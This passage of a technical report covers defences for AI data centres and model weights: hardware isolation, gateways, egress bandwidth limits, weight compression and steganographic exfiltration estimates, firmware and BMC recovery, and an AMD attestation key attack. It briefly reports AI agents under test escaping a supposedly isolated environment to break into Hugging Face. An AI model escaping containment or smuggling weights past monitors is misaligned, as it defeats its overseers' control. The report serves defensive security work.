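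The customer therefore has to trust the people who make the enclosure, inspect it and close it after a repair. A remote customer cannot check the seal and has to rely on the inspector. An attacker may also have copied the weights before the inspection. But the operator can use a broken seal to identify which processor's certificate to revoke, which a verifier cannot work out from the attestation reports.

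## What does separation outside the processor add?

Barriers outside the processor can keep working after an attacker has broken the TEE. An operator can put customers on separate machines, move security controls to cards that a server's own software cannot change, and limit how much data leaves the building. The operator runs most of these barriers, so they give much less protection to a customer who distrusts the operator.

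### One customer per machine

Many side-channel attacks and Rowhammer attacks on GPUs only work if the attacker and the victim share hardware. A cloud company can rule them out by giving each customer a whole server. Amazon Web Services says it reserves CPU cores and memory for each virtual machine, so two customers never share a core or the small caches inside it. They may still share other parts of the chip, such as its largest cache.

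A customer who rents a whole server controls the entire machine and might install altered firmware, which would still be there for the next customer. The operator therefore needs a way to control the server that doesn't depend on the software running on it.

### AWS Nitro

On a traditional cloud server, the hypervisor works with a privileged management system that handles storage, networking and administration. Both run on the same CPUs as the customers' virtual machines. In 2017 AWS introduced Nitro, which moves most of this work to separate cards with their own processors.

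The Nitro cards encrypt network and storage traffic, and the keys exist unencrypted only in the cards' memory. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only route for managing the server from outside, and it authenticates and logs every command. A security chip blocks writes to the main board's permanent storage, so a customer who rents the whole server cannot leave altered firmware behind. AWS (2024) describes the remaining hypervisor as deliberately minimal. It starts and stops virtual machines and divides up the hardware, but has no command line or network software.

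Nitro's components also never open outgoing connections during normal operation, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. They wait for a command, carry it out and return the result. Any outgoing connection from one of them would therefore be a clear warning sign.

AWS says that nobody, including its most privileged staff, can log in to a Nitro server or read a virtual machine's memory. If that is right, a criminal with a stolen administrator account would have no command for copying the model weights, but might still be able to shut the service down. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) cites a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group that supported AWS's claims about the design.

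In 2026 AWS added stronger evidence for one part of the system, the Nitro Isolation Engine. All access to a virtual machine's memory, registers and devices must go through this small program inside the hypervisor. AWS formally verified it, which means proving mathematically that the program meets its specification for every possible input. According to Wilson, the proof is 330,000 lines long.

Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof so far covers the commands for starting, running and removing a virtual machine. It assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. StackWarp and Skyfall exploited faults in AMD's processors, and a proof about the hypervisor cannot rule out such faults. AWS announced the engine for servers with its own Graviton5 CPUs, so a customer who rents GPUs alongside Intel or AMD processors should not assume that the proof applies.

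Nitro greatly reduces the need to trust individual administrators, but customers still have to trust AWS. The company designs the cards, writes their firmware and can update it while customers' virtual machines are running. Live updates get security fixes out quickly, but someone who could approve a malicious update might undo the isolation. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs, which would reduce the trust required for that part of the system.

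### Network cards that enforce the rules

A DPU, a network card with its own processors, can play a similar role in other companies' data centres. *SADRA* (2026) proposes an access-control system for data centres that pool their hardware. It argues that DPUs suit the job because every request that host software sends to another machine has to pass through the card, and the software cannot change the card's rules.

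NVIDIA says cloud companies already use its BlueField DPUs to control the front-end network, which connects servers to users and storage. Software on the host has traditionally configured the cards for the back-end network, which connects GPUs in different servers. This is a problem if a customer has rented the whole machine and controls that software.

NVIDIA's BlueField Astra design for the Vera Rubin rack connects the DPU directly to the back-end network cards, so the operator can set the cards' rules without going through the host. The customer can use the cards to move data but cannot reconfigure them. NVIDIA's announcement describes the design but includes no security tests.

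These cards can have serious flaws of their own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes one in NVIDIA's BlueField and ConnectX cards that could let a user with access to a virtual share of the card run code on the card. Its severity score is 9.0 out of 10. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports another flaw with the same score, which a low-privileged user of a virtual machine could exploit. NVIDIA found this second flaw itself and knew of no attacks. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the patches to 28 July.

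An attacker who took over the card could turn off the rules it enforces, and security software on the host might not detect it. A card that handles storage, networking and monitoring runs a lot of code, which is much harder to verify than a small program such as the Nitro Isolation Engine.

### Keeping keys in separate hardware

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys. Software sends it data to encrypt, decrypt or sign and receives the result without getting access to the key. The guidance document *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends encrypting stored model weights and keeping the keys in an HSM.

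Traditional hardware security modules (HSMs) are separate devices on the network, which delays every operation. Some services avoid the delay by releasing keys to the server, where an attacker may be able to copy them. Microsoft now builds an HSM into every new Azure server. According to TechRadar, keys stay inside it, out of reach of the host's software and the customer's virtual machine.

In the TEE.fail attack, researchers recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory traffic. Keeping the keys in a separate module outside the processor could have helped against this part of the attack, because keys that never leave the module do not cross the memory connection.

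The model weights cannot stay in the module, because the GPUs need them unencrypted. An attacker who controls software that is allowed to use the key can also have the module decrypt the weights. The module still limits later damage, because once the operator has locked the attacker out, the attacker has no key to decrypt the next version of the model.

### A gateway for prompts and answers

A one-way link, or data diode, provides physical separation because it has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A developer could use one to bring training data into a closed cluster, and no software fault could send the weights back along it. The sender gets no confirmation that data have arrived, so it has to send some of them more than once or add error-correcting information.

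A chatbot also has to send answers out. A cross-domain solution can handle this with two one-way links, one in each direction, and a device on each that checks the data passing through. Governments have long used such gateways between networks of different secrecy levels. The UK government lists adapting them to AI without losing performance as an area that still needs research.

Suppose that a hospital uses a text-only model in a closed zone. A gateway could handle a question as follows:

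1. It ends the user's network connection, so that nobody outside has a direct connection to the model's servers.
2. It extracts the prompt and a few permitted settings and discards everything else.
3. It checks that the prompt is valid text, that it is not too long and that each setting is within the permitted range.
4. It builds a new message from the checked values and sends it over the inward link.
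5. The model writes an answer, and the serving software puts it in a fixed format.
6. The outward device checks the format, counts the bytes against a limit and builds another new message for the user.

Rebuilding the messages removes anything that the format does not allow. It cannot remove a harmful meaning from permitted text:

| What someone tries to send | What the gateway can do |
|---|---|
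| A malformed request that exploits a bug in the serving software | Usually reject it or remove the harmful part |
| A program attached to a prompt | Block it, if the service accepts only text |
| A document with hidden instructions for an AI agent | Catch some cases, but the instructions are ordinary text |
| A raw piece of the model weights | Block it, because it is not valid text |
| Weights hidden in the wording of answers | Limit the amount, but not reliably detect it |
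| Another patient's details in an answer | Catch known names or numbers, but not every description |

Hiding data in ordinary content is called steganography. For example, if an answer could use either "quick" or "fast", the choice can carry one bit of information, and the gateway cannot detect it because the sentence looks normal either way. One defence, inference verification, checks whether an answer is what the approved model would have produced, which leaves less room for hidden data.

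Agents make the checks harder because they also send code, files and requests to other services. Each additional format needs its own rules.

A gateway also conflicts with one of the main uses of confidential computing. If the user's device encrypts a prompt so that only the model's TEE can read it, the gateway receives only ciphertext and can check little more than its length. The operator could run the gateway's content checks in another TEE, but the gateway would then depend on the technology it was supposed to back up.

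Separation outside the processor doesn't help if there is another way out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Operators therefore need to test their isolation instead of assuming it works.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are much larger than text answers, so an operator can limit the total rate at which data leave the secure zone to slow the removal of weights while still letting answers through. A model with one trillion 8-bit parameters (1 TB) takes about 28 hours to send out at 10 MB per second, and about 12 days at 1 MB per second.

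The limit only delays the theft, so someone still has to notice it and stop it. A DPU or gateway should enforce the limit, because an attacker who controls a server could remove a limit set in the server's own software.

Compression reduces the time available to stop a theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can compress weights much further than a company that has to run them, because the thief can restore them later and retrain the model to repair the damage. The next table applies two compression levels from the study to the one-trillion-parameter model.

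| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 10 MB/s | Time at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no further compression) | 1 TB | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The evidence for these levels comes from much smaller models. At 1.15 bits, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test after retraining, compared with 56.5% for the original. The score of a model with seven billion parameters fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2%, even at 2.26 bits, but the team gave it only a twentieth as much retraining data. The 0.1-bit figure is speculative because it rests on how closely the restored weights of a larger model matched the originals, and the team did not test how well that model worked.

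### How much traffic does the service need?

A limit that is too low would stop the service from answering its users. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million users a day, each receiving ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes. The total is 3 TB a day, an average of 35 MB per second, so the whole service could not run under a limit of 10 MB per second. The service also sends out three times as much data each day as the one-terabyte model contains.

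An attacker could try to hide the weights in this traffic by having a compromised server send them to fake accounts as part of normal-looking answers. Brown and colleagues estimate the time needed, in days, as:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of up to 10%. With the highest of these values, the formula gives:

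| What users receive | Without compression | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Bandwidth limits therefore suit a text service much better than one that sends video. The number of fake accounts matters just as much. With 2,000 instead of 200,000, all the times in the table would be 100 times as long, so detecting fake accounts also protects the weights.

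The result also depends heavily on the daily chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues assume is 0.1%. At that rate, the compressed theft from the text service, which takes 188 days, would succeed 83% of the time. At 1%, it would succeed only about 15% of the time. The model leaves out the possibility that a more active attacker is easier to detect.

### Making legitimate traffic smaller

An operator can set a tighter limit if the service's own answers take up less space. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested several ways to compress answers. In the most practical one, the large model rewrites its answer more briefly, and the shorter version is then encoded using a smaller model's predictions, so that likely words take fewer bits. The receiver decodes the answer with a copy of the smaller model. This reduced answers to 3–4% of their original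 size.

At that rate, the 35 MB per second in the example above would fall to a little over 1 MB per second. Hidden data would be cut by less, because a compact code contains little waste and an attacker might use a larger share of it. Users would also get shorter answers, and someone outside the secure zone would have to run the smaller model.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried sending only ten bits. A small model wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt at a problem, and a large model answered them. On the easier tests, the small model then solved 23–72% of the problems that it had first got wrong but a larger model could solve. But it solved 19–67% when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from working on the problems for longer. The highest figures come from a set of only 12 problems.

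### Many exits and a few disclosures

The operator needs one limit on the data leaving the whole secure zone, including its backups, logs and management network. If the limit applies only to each server, 100 servers that may each send 1 MB per second can together send 1 TB in less than three hours. Copying a new model to another data centre is a legitimate transfer of a terabyte or more, so it needs a separate, closely supervised route. A network limit also does not prevent someone from physically removing a disk.

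When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it disclosed "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which can block unusual outbound traffic. They are among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic expects to lower the bandwidth limits until stealing the model weights unnoticed becomes very difficult. It says introducing the controls also forced it to find out how data were leaving its systems. The announcement gives no rates, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculations above for Anthropic's models. Public information about other developers' limits is scarce.

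Brown and colleagues also tested changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They had more success with a watermark, a 128-bit label hidden in one layer to record where and when a copy was in use. They could still read the label after further training. This could help a company trace a theft, but they did not test whether a thief could remove the label on purpose.

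### Watching the connections between accelerators

An attacker may first move the weights from a well-guarded GPU server to another machine with less restricted outbound access. Monitoring the connections between accelerators could reveal this, but ordinary network monitoring methods are hard to apply to those connections.

NVLink traffic is hard to monitor, partly because it is so fast. In the B300 tests, two GPUs exchanged 510 GB per second over NVLink, enough to move a one-terabyte model in about two seconds. Large transfers are also normal there, so an alarm based on size would go off constantly. GPUs can read and write each other's memory without involving the operating system, so these transfers leave few of the logs that security teams usually rely on. Encrypting NVLink hides the contents from a monitor as well as from an attacker, and any delay a monitor adds slows down the model.

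Existing products cover only part of the problem. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus runs on the DPU and collects security data from outside the customer's system. BlueField Astra extends the operator's control to the network between servers, but NVLink traffic does not pass through the network cards that Astra controls. The UK programme's research areas include detecting intruders and theft on AI interconnects.

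Restricting which machines can communicate may be easier than inspecting what they send. *SADRA* has the network card check whether each request to another machine's memory is permitted, using fixed hardware steps that keep the delay predictable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests verifying how a cluster is connected, because training the most advanced models requires fast links between accelerators. The proposal is meant for overseeing AI development, but a verified list of permitted connections could also confine an intruder. Neither approach would stop a compromised GPU from misusing a permitted connection.

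Brown and colleagues suggest limiting transfers inside the data centre too. If separate systems generate images and speech, the server with the language model only needs to send them text. An attacker on that server could then send out no more data than a text service allows, even though users receive images and voice. This does not work if one model produces the text, images and speech.

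## How does a data centre withstand and recover from a compromise?

Isolation and limits on outgoing data reduce what an intruder can take, but an operator also needs a plan for when an intruder gets in. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, also known as SP 800-160 volume 2, assumes that a capable attacker will break through the defences and stay inside for a long time. NIST sets four goals for systems that have to keep working anyway:

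| Goal | Meaning | Example in an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Prepare for trouble | List every BMC and its firmware version, and rehearse the loss of a rack |
| Withstand | Keep essential functions running | Pause a training run and use its GPUs to serve customers |
| Recover | Restore functions during and after the attack | Reinstall clean firmware and resume training from a saved state |
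| Adapt | Change the system as threats change | Move the BMCs to a separate, closely watched network |

NIST notes that an operator can withstand an attack without detecting it. Because hardware in a large AI cluster fails so often, the software may already move work off failed servers automatically, and it would do the same if an attacker had crashed them. However, staff may mistake the attack for routine hardware failures.

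During recovery, the operator has to decide how far to trust everything it restores. NIST warns that an attacker may exploit the confusion to get back in, for example by asking a hurried administrator for a temporary password.

### Restoring firmware

A server cannot start without its firmware, so damaged firmware is hard to repair from the server itself. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, set out three principles in a draft for NIST, and NIST published the final version in 2018 as SP 800-193. For a GPU, they could work like this:

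- **Protection:** the GPU accepts a firmware update only if the manufacturer has signed it.
- **Detection:** a root of trust compares the firmware's hash with an approved value before the GPU runs it.
- **Recovery:** if the hashes differ, the root of trust restores a clean copy from memory that ordinary software cannot change.

Recovery in this sense covers only firmware and its critical settings, so the operator needs other backups for the model and the training data.

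AMI, which makes BMC firmware for many server manufacturers, describes three levels of compliance. A "protected" machine blocks unauthorised changes but may be unable to repair itself. A "recoverable" one can detect and repair damage, and a "resilient" one meets all the guidelines. A machine qualifies only if every critical device in it meets the standard, which is demanding because a computer can contain tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware.

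The clean copy can be stored inside the server or on the network. A local copy is available even if the network is down, but it may be out of date. A network copy is easier to keep current, but the operator may need the management network to fetch it, and an attacker who controls the BMCs may be on that network too.

### An exploited flaw in the BMC

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's BMC software (CVE-2024-54085). The software could treat a request from the network as if it came from the BMC's own server, so a remote attacker could gain administrator access to the BMC without a password.

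AMI released a fix on 11 March. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of exploitation at that point and listed the HPE Cray XD670, an AI server, among the affected machines. On 25 June, 106 days after the fix, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. The deadline for action was 16 July, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Like AMD's firmware updates, AMI's fix reaches operators only through each server's manufacturer, which adds to the delay.

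Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that this was the first BMC flaw on CISA's list. It says an attacker could alter firmware, permanently damage hardware with excessive voltage, or force servers into endless restarts. The attacker could also use one BMC to reach others on the management network.

Eclypsium sells products that look for such flaws. It describes the damage that attacks could do, but names no victims and gives no measured losses. CISA's listing, however, is good evidence that criminals or states attack BMCs.

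### Recovering one server

Suppose an AI company rents 100 servers from a cloud operator to run its model. An intruder on the management network exploits the flaw on server 37 and installs altered BMC firmware. In this invented example, the recovery has six steps:

| Step | What the operator and the model's owner do | Telemetry and records they need |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The operator notices a BMC command that matches no employee's session | Management-network traffic, BMC logs stored elsewhere, firmware hashes |
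| Quarantine | The operator disconnects the BMC and moves users to other servers; the owner stops releasing keys to server 37 | A map of network ports and workloads, and a list of machines the BMC contacted |
| Restoration | A separate root-of-trust chip replaces the BMC's firmware with a protected image | Hashes before and after, and the versions of all other firmware |
| Fresh attestation | The server restarts and produces new reports with new nonces | Current reference values and lists of revoked certificates |
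| Key rotation | Both companies replace passwords, certificates and keys that the intruder could have reached | A list of secrets on the server, with their latest uses |
| Return to service | The owner sends test questions, then a small share of users | Error rates, temperatures and outgoing traffic, compared with those of other servers |

Failed logins would not reveal the intruder, because the flaw bypasses the login. The BMC's own log is also unreliable once the intruder controls the BMC, so the operator needs copies on another machine. Network monitoring could still reveal attacks on other machines over the management network, because the BMC has to send that traffic through a switch that the operator can monitor. Eclypsium therefore goes too far in saying that network monitoring cannot detect a compromised BMC.

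The operator should disconnect the BMC at that switch, since a command to the BMC might have no effect. The operator also has to check the other 99 servers, which probably run the same software.

The protected image may have the same flaw if the operator saved it before AMI's fix. In that case, server 37 must stay disconnected until it has the patched version. The intruder may also have used the BMC to change the host's start-up firmware, so the operator has to check that firmware too.

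Fresh attestation has to include the BMC itself, with separate evidence from the BMC's root of trust. A confidential virtual machine's CPU report treats the BMC as untrusted and does not measure its firmware, so the report can be valid while the intruder still controls the BMC.

Replacing the key to the weights means re-encrypting the file with a new key. This protects future copies, but not a copy that the intruder has already taken along with its key.

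### What confidential computing hides from defenders

Security teams often investigate a break-in by copying a machine's memory and searching it for malicious software. The data centre operator cannot do this with a confidential virtual machine, because the hardware that hides the customer's data from the operator also hides the intruder's activity.

| Evidence | What the operator sees with confidential computing |
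|---|---|
| Contents of the virtual machine's private memory | Ciphertext, or nothing useful |
| Programs running inside the virtual machine | Nothing directly |
| GPU performance counters | Nothing in the normal confidential mode |
| When the virtual machine pauses, and the general reason | Still visible |
| Data in memory that the virtual machine shares with the host | Still visible, unless the virtual machine encrypts them |
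| Amount and timing of network traffic | Still visible |

Asad and colleagues describe what the hypervisor can still see under AMD's design, including the timing of pauses and the contents of shared memory. A defender can use some of the same signals that a side-channel attacker uses. For example, a sudden rise in outgoing traffic from a virtual machine that normally sends short answers is suspicious even if the traffic is encrypted.

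The model's owner has to collect the rest of the evidence from inside the virtual machine. The owner's monitoring software should be part of the measured image, because otherwise an intruder on the host could start the virtual machine without it. The software also needs to send its logs out regularly, because stopping the virtual machine destroys the evidence in its memory. These logs can contain users' prompts, so sending them to the operator unencrypted would expose data that the TEE is meant to protect.

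After an attack, the operator therefore has the records from the BMCs and networks, while the owner has the records from the virtual machine. The two companies need to agree in advance what they will share and how quickly. Otherwise, they may spend the first hours of an incident negotiating access to each other's records.

### Repairing a TEE after a flaw

A flaw in the TEE itself requires a different repair, because customers need proof that the operator has installed the fix. AMD gives each layer of its security firmware a security version number, and raises that number when it fixes a serious flaw. The operator can install the new firmware by rewriting the flash memory and restarting, or in some cases while the server is running. The chip then derives a new signing key, and AMD provides a certificate for it.

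According to Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, AMD's processors derive these keys from a chain of hashes. The chip has a secret root seed for the highest possible version, 255. Hashing the seed once gives the secret for version 254, hashing that secret gives the one for version 253, and so on.

A toy version has only five as its highest version and a root seed of 23. Its hash function squares the number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder:

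| Firmware version | Calculation | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Root seed | 23 |
| 4 | 23² = 529 | 44 |
| 3 | 44² = 1,936 | 93 |
| 2 | 93² = 8,649 | 16 |
| 1 | 16² = 256 | 62 |

Suppose version 2 has a flaw and an attacker steals its secret, 16. The attacker can calculate 62, the secret for version 1, but needs to reverse the hash to get 93, the secret for the patched version 3. Anyone could do that with the small numbers in this example by trying them all, but a real seed has 256 bits, which gives too many possible values to try. AMD's processors repeat this process for three layers of firmware, so the final key depends on the versions of all three.

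AMD's original SEV lacked this protection. It used one fixed signing key, so an attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, steal the key and forge reports showing any firmware version.

The attestation report now contains four sets of version numbers, which Asad and colleagues distinguish as follows:

| Version in the report | What it records |
|---|---|
| Launch | The firmware when the virtual machine started |
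| Current | The firmware running now |
| Reported | The version used to derive the signing key |
| Committed | The minimum below which the machine refuses to go |

A virtual machine that started before a live firmware update can have a new current version but an old launch version. Its owner may want to restart it and replace its keys, because an attacker could have stolen them before the update. The committed version matters because it is the oldest firmware the host can still go back to.

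Newer reports also list which fixes were active at launch and which are active now. A verifier needs this because installing new firmware does not always turn on every fix.

After a fix, owners can raise the minimum version they accept. If someone steals one processor's key, AMD can instead revoke that processor's certificate, provided it learns of the theft.

### When an updated machine is still untrustworthy

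In May 2026 Shen and Qin published a way to extract the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. Anyone with the seed can calculate the signing secret for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. An attacker can then sign a false report that the machine has the latest fixes when it is running old or malicious firmware.

The attack combines two flaws. One is in how the read-only start-up code of AMD's Secure Processor handles encrypted firmware, and it lets someone who controls the host run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD disclosed this flaw in 2021 without technical details, and Shen and Qin worked out how to exploit it.

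The other flaw concerns the fuses that store the root seed. A fuse stores one bit, which the chip can change permanently from 0 to 1. AMD blocked software from reading these fuses after start-up, but not from writing to them. The researchers found two ways to exploit this. In the first, they made the processor accept their own firmware as version 255, which receives the root seed itself. In the second, they worked out the seed from how attempted writes changed the keys derived from it.

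AMD had fixed the 2021 flaw in newer firmware and relied on version numbers to identify machines that still ran the old firmware. But the read-only code cannot change, so an attacker can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed and forge the version number.

AMD told the researchers in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because their attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. That argument is weak for a customer with a Milan server, because the new attack defeats the version numbers that were supposed to contain the earlier flaw.

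The researchers suggest several changes:

- Future processors could block writes to these fuses.
- They could also turn on error checks that Milan's design includes but does not use, which would detect many altered fuses.
- AMD could include a hash of the firmware in the key derivation, so that malicious firmware would get a different key. This would make it harder to use several releases with the same version number or to sign with an older version's key.

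The tests used a Milan processor, so they do not show that later generations have the same weakness. A key broker can refuse all Milan processors. AMD signs certificates for each processor family with a separate key, so a thief cannot use a Milan seed to forge a report from a newer processor.

The attack also shows why a BMC flaw can affect confidential computing. Shen and Qin used their test server's BMC to write to its firmware memory. If server 37 had a Milan processor and the intruder also controlled the host, the intruder could have extracted the seed before the operator noticed. Restoring the firmware would remove the malicious code but leave the stolen seed valid. The operator would have to replace the processor and ask AMD to revoke its certificate.

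Customers who do not use attestation face the simpler risk that an attacker could use the start-up flaw to plant malicious code during delivery, and that the server would still start normally. AMD recommends rewriting the firmware memory with an official image.

### Training checkpoints

Asad and colleagues point out that TEEs do not protect availability, so customers have to get it by other means, such as spare machines or a second cloud provider.

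Training runs rely on checkpoints, copies of the model and the training program's state from which the run can resume. Saving them too often wastes time, while saving them too rarely means losing more work after a failure. If c is the time needed to save one, T the time between saves and M the average time between failures, the share of time lost is roughly:

loss = c / T + T / (2M)

The second part assumes that a failure happens, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is lowest when T = √(2cM). Suppose that saving takes 1 minute, during which training stops, and that a failure occurs every 450 minutes. The best interval is then √900, or 30 minutes:

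| Time between checkpoints | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10.0% | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| 30 minutes | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 120 minutes | 0.8% | 13.3% | 14.2% |

The formula leaves out the time needed to restart. It also assumes that failures are random, but an attacker could cause each one just before the next save. At the 30-minute interval, this would raise repeated work from 3.3% to 6.7%.

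An attacker who alters the model without stopping the run causes a worse problem. If the operator discovers the intrusion after 20 days, all 960 half-hourly checkpoints saved since the intrusion began are suspect. To recover, the operator needs an older checkpoint that the intruder could not change or delete, and has to repeat up to 20 days of training. The operator could keep one checkpoint a day for several months in storage that the training cluster can add to but not overwrite.

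Checkpoints contain the model weights, so they need the same protection against theft as the finished model. The operator also has to back up the encryption keys, since an encrypted checkpoint cannot be restored without them.

### Returning to approved weights

For a model already in service, the owner can keep signed hashes of approved weights and have the measured serving software check the weights against them when it loads a model. If someone tampers with the current version, the owner can restore an earlier one. But an attacker might force the service to load an old model with a known weakness, such as one that is easier to trick into revealing private data. Weights therefore need a minimum version too, which the owner must be able to raise without losing every usable backup.

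### Spare servers

Spare capacity determines how quickly an operator can fix a flaw without stopping the service. Suppose a BMC update takes 40 minutes on each of 100 servers. If the service can run on 90 servers, the operator can update ten at a time and finish in 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the service needs 98, the operator can update only two at a time, which takes more than 33 hours.

Each replacement server must also pass attestation and load the weights, which can take from seconds to several minutes. The key broker therefore needs a backup too.

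Spares do not help much if the attacker can reach them too. Eclypsium warns that an attacker could make thousands of servers restart endlessly, which only someone in the building could stop. Ten technicians, each taking 15 minutes per server, would need 50 hours to fix 2,000 servers. Keeping some spares on a separate management network could prevent one intruder from disabling everything.

### Dependence on one GPU vendor

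NIST recommends diversity as well as redundancy, because identical machines can all fail for the same reason. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs from one company has plenty of redundancy, but a bad driver update or a firmware flaw could affect all of them. An outage at the vendor's attestation service could also stop servers from getting keys when they restart.

Using a second vendor's accelerators reduces this risk, but the company must adapt its serving software and run a second set of attestation checks. The second design also gives attackers more to study. NIST acknowledges that its techniques can conflict in this way. A company could keep a smaller, less valuable model on the second vendor's chips for emergencies. Users would get worse answers during an outage, but the company would not have to put its best model on a less secure chip.

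### Power and cooling

An attack on the cooling system can take effect within seconds, because a full GB300 rack draws 142 kilowatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. If an attacker stopped the pumps on a rack containing 50 litres of water, and all the heat went into that water, its temperature would rise by about 0.7 °C per second, or 20 °C in 30 seconds.

No administrator could respond in time, so the rack needs sensors that automatically reduce its power or switch it off. These sensors should work without the network and ignore remote commands to disable them. The attack would then cause an outage instead of destroying the GPUs. To restore service, the operator would also have to check the pump and valve settings, because clean servers would overheat again if the attacker had changed those settings.

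Some proposals would link these controls more closely to the computers they serve. The programme of a July 2026 NIST workshop included a talk on AI agents that manage computing, liquid cooling and energy together. Such a system might save energy, but an intruder who compromised the agent could disrupt all three. Fixed limits built into the pumps and power equipment would restrict what the agent could do, whatever instructions it received.

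## Who relies on these protections, and what do standards require?

Apple, Google and Meta use attested hardware to hide some user requests from their own staff. AI developers have disclosed much less about using it to protect model weights. Most standards for this hardware are still drafts, and the laws that apply to it rarely name a specific technology.

### Services that hide users' requests

When an iPhone or Mac cannot handle an AI request itself, it can send it to Private Cloud Compute, a service Apple announced in June 2024. The servers use Apple's own chips. According to Apple's published design, a server deletes each request after answering it, and administrators cannot log in and read it.

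Apple records every software release in a public log that it can add to but not edit, and the user's device encrypts a request only for servers that attest to running a release in the log. Researchers can run the same software on a Mac and read part of the source code, and Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. But researchers cannot inspect the servers. Apple says it photographs the components before sealing each server and turning on a tamper switch, and that an outside observer monitors the process. Users have to trust Apple on this, since it makes the chips, signs the attestation and runs the service.

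Google's Private AI Compute has a similar aim. The security company NCC Group reviewed it and found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses. The leak could have identified a user in some conditions, but Google considered the risk low because so many people share the relay. NCC Group also found three flaws in the attestation system that could have interrupted the service. It concluded that the design greatly limits who can access users' data, unless Google as an organisation decides to read it.

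Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, so the attestation includes signatures that Meta cannot produce. But Meta operates the servers, and an operator could still try physical attacks that the chipmakers do not claim to prevent. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system and found that the confidential virtual machine loaded some settings after the hardware had measured it. A malicious host could have used those settings to run its own code without changing the attestation report. Meta fixed the flaw.

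Auditors can find design mistakes, as Trail of Bits did, but they examine one version at a single point in time. Users therefore also need attestation to confirm which version a server is running now. The Confidential Computing Consortium makes part of this point by calling cloud providers' certifications governance assurances rather than cryptographic guarantees.

### What companies disclose about weights

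Large cloud companies rent out components that customers can use to build their own protection. Microsoft opened confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs to all Azure customers in 2024, and Google Cloud has a similar service, which CENSUS tested while it was in preview. A customer can use these services to hide either its data or its model weights from the cloud company, but it has to set up the attestation checks and the key broker itself.

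RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists Azure, Google Cloud and AWS Nitro Enclaves among the commercial options. Nitro Enclaves have no access to GPUs, however, so they are better suited to handling keys than to running large models. The list also includes Mithril Security's AICert, with a warning that it was still under development in August 2025 and should not be used in production.

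Anthropic and OpenAI have published ideas for protecting weights with confidential computing, but have said less about their own use of it. The report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic gives design principles for a service that protects both weights and prompts. The controls Anthropic says it has in place, such as limits on outgoing data, mostly operate outside the processor. In May 2024 OpenAI called for the industry to develop GPUs that can attest to their state and to keep weights encrypted until they reach an authorised GPU. When it described its own research systems a month later, it emphasised access approvals, private connections to storage and restrictions on outgoing traffic.

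| Operator | Whose secrets the hardware protects | Status of what it has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Google and Meta | Users', from the company's own staff and intruders | Running services |
| Azure and Google Cloud | The customer's data or weights, from the cloud company | Running services that the customer must configure |
| Anthropic | Users' and the developer's | Design principles for confidential inference; other controls in use |
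| OpenAI | Mainly the developer's | A proposal for attested GPUs; other controls in use |

Apple publishes more evidence about its protections than developers guarding their own model weights do, because it has to convince users that it cannot read their requests. Those developers have nobody outside to convince, and a detailed description might help an attacker. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they have no such protection, but it does mean that outsiders cannot check.

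### How many organisations use confidential computing?

The most quoted adoption figures come from a survey by the research company IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology. VentureBeat reports that 75% of organisations were "adopting" confidential computing. That total combines the 18% that had it in production with the 57% that were running pilots, so fewer than a quarter of the "adopters" had it in production. The figures also cover all confidential computing, so a bank that keeps its payment keys in an enclave would count even if it had never used a confidential GPU.

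In the survey, 84% of respondents had problems checking attestation and 75% reported a skills shortage. These less flattering results are easier to believe than the others, because the consortium had no reason to exaggerate them.

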